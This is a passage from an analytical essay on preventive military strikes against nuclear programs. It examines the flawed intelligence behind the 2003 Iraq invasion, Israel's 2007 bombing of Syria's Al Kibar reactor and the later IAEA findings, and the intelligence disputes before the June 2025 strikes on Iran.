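The agencies were highly confident that they were missing something, although they admitted that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of Iraq's programs. They were least sure about what Saddam would do. They thought he was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being, because being caught would give Washington a stronger reason for war. They judged that he would probably attempt such attacks if he feared that an invasion was about to end his rule. Anyone who believed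 the whole estimate therefore had reason to worry that an invasion would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program. It accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire the means to build them. But it found the evidence for a comprehensive program inadequate, and it refused to predict when Iraq would finish work that the bureau "does not now see happening". It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The bureau still overestimated what Iraq was doing, though by much less than the other intelligence agencies.

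The public saw a version that expressed less doubt. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), an unclassified version released the same month, omitted the words "we judge" from the opening sentence and the pointer to the State Department's dissent. The White House released excerpts of the classified text in July 2003, four months after the invasion. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the wording missing from the 2002 public version.

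### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminum alloy, and they later obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. Iraq wanted more than 100,000 of the tubes. President Bush and senior officials widely described them as key parts for centrifuges (Albright 2003, *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*).

The CIA's analysts concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors, the spinning parts of centrifuges. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, strengthened that belief by telling them that the tubes would make poor rocket casings. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, disagreed. It thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for good rotors, and that Iraq more likely wanted them for an 81-millimeter artillery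 rocket it already built. The State Department's analysts agreed with the Energy Department.

Both uses were physically possible. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that tubes of this width could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. The centrifuge that Iraq had developed with German help before 1991 would have done four to five times as much work per machine. With the aluminum tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough material for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country seeking a bomb had ever run.

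The Army's experts had made a simple mistake. Iraq's existing rockets used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness. Iraq had declared the rockets to inspectors in 1996, and the Energy Department had circulated the measurements in August 2001, but the two main Army analysts said they were unaware of these. A CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected the suggestion in early September 2002, saying that it didn't need the information because the tubes were for centrifuges.

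Other clues were weaker than they seemed. The estimate cited a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of how much Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes made to looser standards. Iraq's demand for very precise tubes was harder to explain. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that engineers had tightened the specifications to try to make the rockets more accurate, partly because they feared a demanding boss. It acknowledged that this explanation was incomplete, since Iraq was accepting cruder tubes made in Iraq for the same rockets shortly before the war.

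The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, and a report that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The documents behind that report were forgeries, and one dated a meeting to Wednesday, 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The department's analyst later conceded to the Robb-Silberman commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't reviving the program. Nearly all the agencies endorsed the conclusion that Iraq was reviving it, but their reasons partly contradicted each other.

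National Journal (2006) reported that the one-page summary of the estimate written for President Bush recorded both departments' dissents on the tubes. The public got a vaguer account. Britain's official Chilcot inquiry into the war notes in *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* that the CIA's public paper said the tubes "could be used in a centrifuge enrichment program" and acknowledged that some doubted this was their purpose. Everyone agreed that the tubes could be used this way, but they disagreed about whether Iraq intended to do so.

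### Curveball

The main evidence that Iraq had biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who was seeking asylum in Germany. He claimed that Iraq made the weapons in mobile plants that could evade inspectors. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's intelligence agency distributed almost 100 reports based on his claims. Largely because of these reports, American analysts went from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them.

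The Germans questioned Curveball themselves and would not let the Americans question him. The Pentagon office that passed on his reports considered itself a "conduit" and did not vet him, because it thought that was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge only whether his story was detailed, technically sound and consistent with what they already believed, and it was. A trained engineer who knew what people suspected of Iraq might well be able to invent a story that passed those tests.

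There were plenty of warnings that Curveball might be unreliable. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route his mobile plants supposedly took. The analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool them. In April 2002 a foreign service said that some of his behavior was typical of people it would normally consider fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he said.

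The estimate attributed its claims about the mobile plants to three sources besides Curveball, each of whom had supplied a single report. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had forgotten to withdraw his report, so analysts went on using it. Another took back his story after the war.

In the autumn of 2002 a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be making things up. That December one of the division chief's officers argued at a CIA meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A biological weapons analyst argued just as hard that his reports were sound, and she prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell then used Curveball's claims in his speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly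 before the speech. McLaughlin says he doesn't remember any such warning, and the commission did not resolve the conflict between their accounts.

The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had invented the story. RFE/RL quotes him as saying, "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime."

### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after four years away. Resolution 1441, which the Security Council had passed earlier that month, gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm.

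On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear program in 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites. They had examined Iraq's design documents and purchase records and concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. They had also compared the Niger documents with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the Niger documents were fake. ElBaradei added that most of the Iraqi industrial sites the inspectors visited had decayed badly since 1998, which made a secret revival less likely.

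Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, was more cautious. According to the United Nations (2003) record of the same meeting, his teams had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, without notice and nearly always with prompt access. They had found no mobile weapons plants or underground factories, but they had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq had begun to destroy. Iraq still could not account for all the anthrax and nerve agent it had once had, and only ten of the thirty-eight people his inspectors wanted to interview in private had agreed. Blix thought that settling the remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

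Powell and the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, were not persuaded. They argued that Iraq had not cooperated immediately and fully, as the resolution required, and had made its recent concessions only because an army was waiting on its borders. France, Russia and China wanted the inspections to continue. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

Powell and Straw had a point about the army. Inspectors had been out of Iraq from 1998 until the United States threatened war, and keeping a large force in the desert for many months would have been expensive. But American agencies estimated that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2007 unless it got fissile material from abroad, so the nuclear threat allowed time for the months of inspection Blix wanted. The inspectors had also checked the two most alarming claims, about the tubes and the mobile plants, and had found no evidence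 to support either.

### The three inquiries

The Iraq Survey Group's final report, in 2004, reached firmer conclusions than the inspectors had been able to. It found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and never restarted it. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and the trailers that American troops had taken for mobile weapons plants were for making hydrogen. Much of the destruction was done in secret and without proper records, which is one reason Iraq could not later prove that the weapons were gone. Only a few people around Saddam knew about some of these decisions.

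Supporters of the war can also cite some of the group's findings. It concluded that Saddam wanted to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and that he had let others suspect he was armed partly to deter Iran. Sanctions were under growing strain in 2002, so supporters can argue that the invasion stopped a later program. But a wish to rearm someday is a much weaker reason for war than the stockpiles the public had heard about. The group also found that Iraq's ability to rebuild its nuclear program had been declining since 1991, and Resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to stay and monitor Iraq.

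The Robb-Silberman commission told Bush that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraqi weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. It blamed poor evidence and poor analysis. It thought the agencies could reasonably have suspected Iraq but should have told policymakers how little evidence they had. It found no sign that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgment. The commission had no authority to investigate how the administration used the intelligence, so it could not say whether administration officials had been honest.

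The Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that Britain had joined the invasion in March 2003 before exhausting the peaceful ways of disarming Iraq. It also found that Prime Minister Tony Blair's government had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified. British intelligence had never seriously examined the possibility that Iraq had no hidden weapons left.

### Why the mistake was hard to correct

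The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure in detail, argues that the analysts overcorrected for their mistake before the 1991 war, when they expected Iraq to need until the late 1990s to build a nuclear weapon. In his view, they were so determined not to underestimate Iraq again that they gave too much weight to scattered evidence that it was rearming.

They also assumed that Iraq was hiding its weapons, which made their theory almost impossible to disprove. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. In a memorandum on the mobile plants, quoted in *Case Study*, the CIA reasoned that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

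An analyst who assumes that Iraq is very good at hiding weapons programs will learn almost nothing from a search that finds none. Suppose the analyst is 80 percent sure that Iraq has an active program, and that inspectors would detect such a program nine times in ten. If they search and find nothing, the analyst's confidence should fall to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20), or about 29 percent. If inspectors would detect the program only half the time, confidence should fall to 67 percent. If they would detect it only one time in twenty, confidence should fall only to 79 percent.

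Intelligence agencies needed to examine Iraq's skill at deception as closely as its weapons. Inspectors in 2003 could go anywhere without notice, unlike in the 1980s. Iraq had hidden its biological program until 1995 from inspectors who also had strong powers, so the fear of hidden weapons had some basis. But the agencies treated the deception as a known fact, when they should have asked what they would expect to see if Iraq were telling the truth.

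Jervis doubts that better analysis would have produced the right answer. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, had obstructed inspectors for years and seemed to have no other reason to risk his own overthrow. Jervis thinks a careful analyst would still have concluded that Iraq probably had active programs, though with much less certainty. This argument is persuasive for October 2002 but less so for March 2003, after three months of inspections. Jervis himself finds it striking that American and British intelligence made no new assessment between those dates.

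### Had the leaders already decided?

Many critics think the intelligence hardly mattered because Bush and Blair had already chosen war. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) quotes Paul Pillar, a former senior American intelligence officer, who says that Bush would have found his case for invasion "stood on its head" if he had read the intelligence agencies' estimate. He explains that the agencies did not expect Saddam to use his weapons against the United States unless it invaded. The administration did not request the estimate, which also suggests that it was not waiting for the findings. In a July 2002 note published by the Chilcot inquiry, Blair told Bush, "I will be with you, whatever". Early in 2003, when an intelligence officer questioned the use of Curveball, a superior replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had or hadn't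 said.

The usual reply is that most foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, believed Iraq had such weapons. They were under no pressure from Bush to believe it. The American agencies had also formed much of their view before Bush took office, and resisted strong pressure from the administration to say that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda. This is good evidence that the analysts were sincere.

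The suspicion that Iraq had hidden weapons did not by itself compel anyone to invade. France and Germany shared much of it and still wanted more inspections, while the US and British governments were more willing to use force and less willing to wait. But a false warning can do great harm even when leaders use it mainly to persuade other people. This one helped Bush win a vote in Congress and Blair win one in Parliament, and Blair in particular would have struggled to go to war without it.

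### What the war cost

The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2023 that violence had directly killed about 280,000 to 315,000 people in Iraq since the invasion, including 187,000 to 210,000 civilians. These figures include deaths in the later war against Islamic State, which grew out of the insurgency that followed the invasion. About 4,500 American and 179 British service members also died.

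Indirect deaths, from causes such as failing hospitals and dirty water, are much harder to count. In 2013 Amy Hagopian and colleagues published an estimate, based on a survey of 2,000 Iraqi households, that about 405,000 more people died between March 2003 and mid-2011 than would have died at prewar rates. The uncertainty range was 48,000 to 751,000. They attributed more than 60 percent of these deaths to violence, which leaves up to roughly 160,000 from indirect causes. The 405,000 total can't be added to the Brown figures, because the two overlap. No comparably careful estimate of indirect deaths exists for the years since 2011.

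The Brown project put American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, or $2.9 trillion including projected veterans' care until 2050. The estimate doesn't separate the cost of the 2003 invasion from the later campaign against Islamic State, and it excludes Iraqi losses.

The intelligence failure did not cause all of this harm. The occupation was badly run, and the invasion could have led to the same civil war even if it had found weapons. Harm on this scale is also not typical of a preventive strike. The raid on Osirak killed eleven people, whereas in 2003 the United States conquered a country of about 25 million people and dissolved its army.

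An air strike based on a false warning would usually kill far fewer people than an invasion, but the attacker might never learn of its mistake. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraqi military and suspected weapons sites for four days in Operation Desert Fox. The 2002 US intelligence estimate reported that Iraq had since "largely rebuilt" the missile and biological weapons facilities damaged in the bombing. The agencies learned that Iraq had no biological weapons only after an army had occupied and searched the country.

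## Does correct identification justify a strike? Al Kibar, 2007

In the spring of 2007, four years after the United States invaded Iraq, Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, told the Bush administration that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. His central claim was correct, unlike the earlier one about Iraq's weapons programs. According to Ynetnews, he brought photographs to the office of the CIA's director, Michael Hayden. President Bush accepted that the site was a reactor but declined to bomb it, and Israel bombed it on 6 September.

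### How analysts recognized a reactor

American intelligence had followed the project for years without knowing what it was. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), given to reporters seven months after the raid, officials dated nuclear contacts between North Korea and Syria to about 1997. By 2005 they had signs of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region, and satellite pictures showed a large, unexplained building near the river. From above it didn't look like a reactor, because it had no obvious cooling system, ventilation or power supply.

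Dozens of handheld photographs, taken inside and outside the building at several stages of construction, settled the question of what it was. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to those in satellite pictures. The interior shots showed a steel-lined concrete vessel with a grid of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, much like the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea made its plutonium. The exterior had the same outline as Yongbyon until the builders hid it behind thin walls and a false roof.

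A reporter at the briefing objected that the design went back to Calder Hall, a British reactor, and had long been public. Its likeness to the Yongbyon reactor is therefore only modest evidence of North Korean help. But the officials also described repeated visits by Yongbyon staff and showed a photograph, taken in Syria, of the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with Syria's atomic energy chief.

This type of reactor suits bomb-making far better than Osirak did. It runs on natural uranium, which is more than 99 percent uranium-238, so plutonium forms in the fuel itself, without an added blanket of uranium. The IAEA later estimated Al Kibar's power at 25 megawatts or more. Reactors like this make roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, so at 25 megawatts one would produce 6 or 7 kilograms in a year of fairly steady running, about enough for one bomb.

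Analysts also looked for innocent explanations. The building had no power lines or switching equipment, so it could not supply electricity, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the administration assigned "red teams" to look for other explanations, and they found no plausible ones. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, recalled general agreement that "we could not find an alternative to this being a nuclear reactor."

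### High confidence in a reactor, low confidence in a weapons program

According to the officials at the 2008 briefing, the intelligence agencies told Bush they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had worked together on nuclear matters for years. They had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons program.

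The rating was low partly because there was no plant near Al Kibar to separate plutonium from the spent fuel, as there is next to Yongbyon. The officials agreed that the project made no sense without one. Hayden also told Bush that he couldn't find the team that would design and assemble a warhead, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*, from Yaakov Katz's history of the raid.

Yet the agencies told Bush they believed the reactor was for weapons. One official explained that "low" described how much physical evidence they had, not how strongly they believed the conclusion. Most people will misread "low confidence" as "probably not".

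Their inference was a good one. Syria had spent heavily and taken a large political risk to secretly build a reactor that was well suited only to making plutonium. Capability is usually weak evidence of intent, but it is stronger evidence when a facility has only one plausible use. The absence of a separation plant and weapon designers meant that Syria was probably years from a usable bomb. It was weaker evidence that Syria wasn't seeking one, because a state can build a separation plant after the reactor starts and can hide warhead work in an ordinary building.

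### Why Bush declined and Israel went ahead

Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked Bush to destroy the reactor, and Vice President Cheney wanted to do it. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, proposed telling the IAEA, demanding immediate inspections and a halt to construction, and going to the Security Council if Syria refused. Bush sided with Rice, according to Daily Alert's summary of an account by Elliott Abrams, a White House official at the time. Gates strongly opposed a strike. Abrams writes in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that Gates expected an Israeli attack to be disastrous and wanted to put the whole relationship with Israel in question if it went ahead.

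In his memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush recalls telling Olmert that he couldn't justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. The Brookings Institution's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) attributes his caution to the failure over Iraq, which had left the agencies unwilling to support another attack based mainly on intelligence. People who were in the meetings still argue about this. In *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011), Abrams, Cohen and Edelman call the journalist Bob Woodward's critical account of Cheney's position "revisionist and misleading".

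Israel's leaders regarded the reactor as a threat to the country's existence, and they thought any strike had to come before Syria loaded the fuel. After that, bombing could spread radioactive material into the Euphrates, as the Hudson Institute explains in its review of Katz's book. Begin had faced the same kind of deadline at Osirak, but the evidence for this deadline was better. Once Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August, American analysts expected no further visible sign before the reactor started, which they thought was weeks or months away.

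The demand for inspections in Rice's plan would have alerted Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, that his reactor had been discovered, and he could have rushed to fuel it while diplomats argued. But he might also have given in. The Americans had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force, and the reactor was still an easy target while it was unfueled. The photographs would have made an unusually strong case at the Security Council. Israel attacked before anyone could find out whether exposure would have been enough to make Assad give up the reactor.

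Israel deliberated for months before the strike. According to the Washington Institute, a small group of senior Israelis, including the intelligence chiefs, signed secrecy agreements and met most Fridays from late March to early September. American officials said that Israel neither requested nor received a "green light", and that the United States had exchanged intelligence with Israel but supplied no targeting information.

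### Why Syria did not retaliate

Begin announced the Osirak raid the day after it happened. In 2007 neither Israel nor the United States confirmed what Israel had hit. An administration official said at the 2008 briefing that Syria would have felt "great pressure to retaliate" if the news had come out and been confirmed. The administration told 22 members of Congress in autumn 2007 and waited until April 2008 to tell the rest. The Washington Times (2008) reported that leading members complained about the administration's "veil of secrecy". Israel did not publicly take responsibility until March 2018 (Mosaic, *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel's 2007 Bombing*, 2018).

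Syria also had reason to say little. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and should have declared the reactor, so a public campaign for revenge would have led others to ask what Israel had destroyed. Syrian crews removed equipment at night and under tarpaulins. On 10 October they blew up what was left, then buried it and put a new building on top. Assad denied that there had been any nuclear facility, and for seven months no government publicly contradicted him with evidence.

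Israel's silence about the strike probably helped prevent Syrian retaliation, but one case can't show that it was necessary. Syria had not hit back in 2003 when Israel openly bombed a camp near Damascus, and Iraq did not retaliate for Osirak, though it was busy fighting Iran. Assad would have lost a war with Israel, and that may be most of the reason he did not retaliate.

The secrecy also did some damage, because the IAEA heard about the reactor only in 2008, months after Syria had cleared the site. Israel had identified the building correctly, so the delay mostly harmed the historical record. But a government that bombed the wrong building and kept the strike equally secret might never be held accountable.

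### What inspectors found, 2008 to 2026

While Assad was in power, IAEA inspectors visited the site only once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said they came from Israel's missiles. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) called this improbable, given the shape and spread of the particles. Syria also said the pumps on the river supplied a water-treatment plant about five kilometers away. But before the bombing, the pipes ran to the building and back to the river, and Syria connected them to the treatment plant only afterwards.

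Some of the other evidence was inconclusive, because the graphite particles were too small to test for reactor-grade purity and the steel could have had other uses. The agency concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" and regretted that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts. In June the IAEA's board (2011) found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

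Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors much wider access. In July 2026 it told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material. Inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach it, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes was in finished fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. A reactor of the Yongbyon type holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had roughly one full load. Excavation at Al Kibar uncovered the cooling system. The agency also confirmed the existence of a plant where Syria had made the fuel, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026).

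When reporters asked in 2008 where Syria would get its fuel, American officials had no answer. The rods provide one, and they make the American estimate of an early start more believable, although public reports don't say when Syria made them. They also show that the raid left a full load of fuel untouched, which stayed in Syria through thirteen years of civil war.

Inspectors have not reported a separation plant or any warhead design work. They found no nuclear material or equipment at two other sites they visited in August 2026, though some samples were still being analyzed in September. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the reactor was "very efficient" at making material for weapons, but that "intentions cannot be judged". The board closed the file on 9 September (Fares, 2026, *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file*). Britain's delegate, Farrey, said that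 her government still wanted to know where the uranium had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). The agencies were right about the reactor, and their judgment about a weapons program is more plausible than it was in 2007, though it still rests on inference.

### The best case for prevention

Advocates of early strikes have good reason to like this example. The target really was a secret reactor, the attack destroyed it, no war followed, and there is no public evidence that Syria began another. Supporters also point out, as Mosaic does, that the area later became the heartland of Islamic State, which took most of the province in 2014.

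A reactor that started in early 2008 could have made 35 to 40 kilograms of plutonium by then. Islamic State might not have captured any of it, since Assad's army held part of the nearby city of Deir ez-Zor throughout the siege and would presumably have fought harder for a reactor or moved the fuel. The group could not easily have separated plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel rods, though it could have spread contamination or threatened to. Assad himself was a more likely danger, because his forces used chemical weapons against Syrians during the war and a bomb might have protected him from foreign intervention.

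Nobody in 2007 defended the strike by predicting Islamic State, so the group's later rise can't show that Israel reasoned well. It does support the more general point that a reactor can outlast the government that built it. It also supports Rice's side of the argument, because if Syria had given up the reactor under pressure in 2007, it would have had no plutonium in 2014 either.

Correctly identifying the reactor doesn't settle whether the strike was legal. Syria broke its safeguards agreement by hiding the reactor, but the remedy for that is a report to the Security Council, and an unfueled reactor is far from an imminent attack. Nineteen years later, in *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), Iran's delegation to the IAEA was still condemning the raid and asking for Israel to be held accountable. Iran has an obvious interest in that argument, but this doesn't affect its merits. Israel's moral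 case is stronger than its legal one. The raid destroyed a reactor with no plausible civilian purpose, at a remote site, with few reported deaths. Someone who thinks preventive attacks are occasionally right should probably accept this one, unless they think Israel should have given Rice's plan a few weeks first.

### How often the same conditions occur

Four conditions kept the raid small and its risks low. The essential equipment was in one building. The reactor was not yet running, so bombing it released little radiation. Syria had not declared the reactor, which gave Assad a reason to stay quiet. Syria also had no hope of winning a war against Israel. Other programs that governments attacked or considered attacking compare as follows.

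| Program | One known site | Not yet running | Undeclared | Target unlikely to hit back hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | No | No | China had no duty to declare it | No |
| Osirak, 1981 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, while Iraq was fighting Iran |
| Yongbyon, 1994 | Uncertain | No | Partly; North Korea's plutonium figures didn't add up | No |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | Yes, for the reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
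| Iran, 2025 | No | No | Mostly declared | No; its defenses were weak but it had many missiles |

Only Al Kibar meets all four. Five cases are too few to give a rate, but the combination will probably stay rare, because a site hidden so well that its exposure would embarrass the state is also hard to find in time. American intelligence noticed the contacts between Syria and North Korea years before it knew their purpose, and only about five months passed between the conclusive photographs and the raid. If the photographs had arrived a year later, the reactor might already have been running.

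The route to the bomb also matters. A plutonium reactor is large, needs a lot of cooling water and can't be moved, whereas a state can hide or disperse centrifuges. Bombing centrifuges carries less risk of radioactive fallout than bombing a running reactor, so the attacker doesn't face the same deadline to strike before the site starts operating, but it can't expect to end the program by destroying one building.

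## Is capability without a decision enough? Iran, June 2025

Unlike Syria, which had hidden a single reactor, Iran had declared its enrichment plants, and inspectors were still visiting them two days before Israel attacked. American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Iran could make the material for a bomb within days or weeks. They also agreed, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not given the order to build one. Israel struck on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The case for the attack therefore depends on what Iran could do, and on how soon anyone would have noticed if Khamenei had ordered a bomb.

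### What Iran had, and what inspectors could not explain

On the day of the attack, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). That was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Fortune (2025) reported that Iran had added almost 134 kilograms between the agency's February and May reports, or roughly one more bomb's worth every month. A crude device could use the 60 percent material without further enrichment, but it would need more of it.

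Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at three declared plants, one of them inside a mountain at Fordow. Nobody outside Iran knew how many it had elsewhere. Iran had stopped letting inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and the IAEA said it could never reconstruct the missing records.

The agency also had older questions. In his *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that June, Grossi said inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. Iran had cleaned up the sites and given answers that were not technically credible. The IAEA concluded that the sites had belonged to a secret nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept leftover nuclear material or contaminated equipment from that program at Turquzabad until 2018, then moved it to a location the agency did not know.

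These were real violations, but they mostly concerned work that had ended twenty years earlier. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* noted that the agency's May report found "no credible indications" of an ongoing secret program of that kind. Grossi also said that he could not give any assurance that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful. Both can be true, since inspectors with limited access may find no sign of a weapons program and still be unable to rule one out. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group that follows Iran closely, was less reassured and complained that the report left out Iranian efforts to overcome the main technical obstacles to a weapon.

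On 12 June the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to DW, and two members did not vote. The resolution, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), also supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States. The board put off sending the formal report to the Security Council and did not vote to do so until September 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

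Iran answered the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and better centrifuges for Fordow. The IAEA arranged to inspect the plant the next day, 13 June, but had to cancel because of the attack.

### Where American and Israeli intelligence disagreed

In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told senators that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon (Gabbard 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*). She also warned, though this got less attention, that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians had begun to talk openly about building a bomb, which had probably emboldened officials who wanted one.

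The Israeli government described more advanced work in *Operation "Rising Lion" and the Iranian nuclear program and ballistic missiles threat* (2025). It said weapons work had accelerated in recent months under SPND, an Iranian defense ministry organization that had inherited staff from the country's old weapons program. The work it described included neutron initiators, which start a bomb's chain reaction, and systems for setting off the bomb's explosives at many points at once.

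Both countries agreed on much of this. From about March 2024 their agencies had noticed Iranian scientists doing computer modeling, explosives work and metals research that would help in building a weapon. By early 2025 the agencies thought a team was looking for a faster route to a crude device. US officials said this work could shorten the path to a bomb but was not a restarted weapons program. They took it seriously enough that by July 2024 US intelligence had dropped its public statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

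Two Israeli claims went further. Proto Thema (2025), summarizing a report in The Economist, says that Israel, in a secret dossier, accused Iranian scientists of hiding nuclear material from the IAEA and of planning to meet the commanders of Iran's missile force. The meeting would have suggested that Iran was starting to fit a warhead to a missile. American agencies were skeptical of these claims, according to The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war*. This was a disagreement about facts, such as whether the hidden material existed.

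The two countries also gave very different figures for how long Iran would need to build a weapon once ordered to do so. CBS News reported the testimony of General Michael Kurilla, the American commander in the Middle East. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Mossad's estimate and one of the American ones. The CIA's figure comes from Ynet's *Operation Narnia*, an account of an investigation by The Washington Post and the television program Frontline. The longest comes from Lillis and Cohen's CNN report, *Israel says Iran was racing toward a nuclear weapon*, which relied on unnamed officials.

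| Who made the estimate | What Iran would have | Time after an order |
|---|---|---|
| General Kurilla | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | 1 week |
| General Kurilla | Weapons-grade uranium for ten bombs | 3 weeks |
| Mossad | A crude device | 15 days |
| CIA | A crude device that a missile could not carry | About 6 months |
| US intelligence | A deliverable weapon | At least 3 months |
| US intelligence officials speaking to CNN | A weapon Iran could deliver to a target of its choice | Up to 3 years |

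CSIS attributes the gap between American and Israeli estimates mainly to definitions, since Americans tend to count the time to a deliverable weapon and Israelis the time to a crude one. That explains much of the gap, but Mossad and the CIA were both estimating the time to a crude device. Their estimates differed by a factor of twelve, so unless they started counting at different points, at least one was badly wrong.

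The rest of the dispute was about how much warning is enough. According to Ynet, neither the CIA nor Mossad believed that Iran had begun turning its uranium into a weapon. But by the spring of 2025, Israeli analysts no longer trusted themselves to find out in time if Khamenei secretly ordered a bomb. If spies need two months to learn of the order, governments have four months to respond to a crude device that takes six months to build, but no time to respond to one that takes 15 days. Israel's agencies had recent reason to doubt their own warning because they had failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A small country like Israel might also care less than the United States whether a bomb would arrive by missile or by truck.

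The politicians were less careful. Netanyahu told Fox News that Iran had a secret plan to turn its uranium into weapons and was "marching very quickly". When a reporter reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he replied, "I don't care what she said." Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish the assembly. Her statement was about capability, so it did not contradict her testimony.

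### Why being close to a bomb did not protect Iran

Iran had hoped that being able to build a bomb quickly would give it some of the protection of owning one. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, traces that hope from October 2023 to early 2025 in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* He writes that Iran's defenses had three parts: allied armed groups such as Hezbollah, a large missile force, and the option of building a nuclear weapon.

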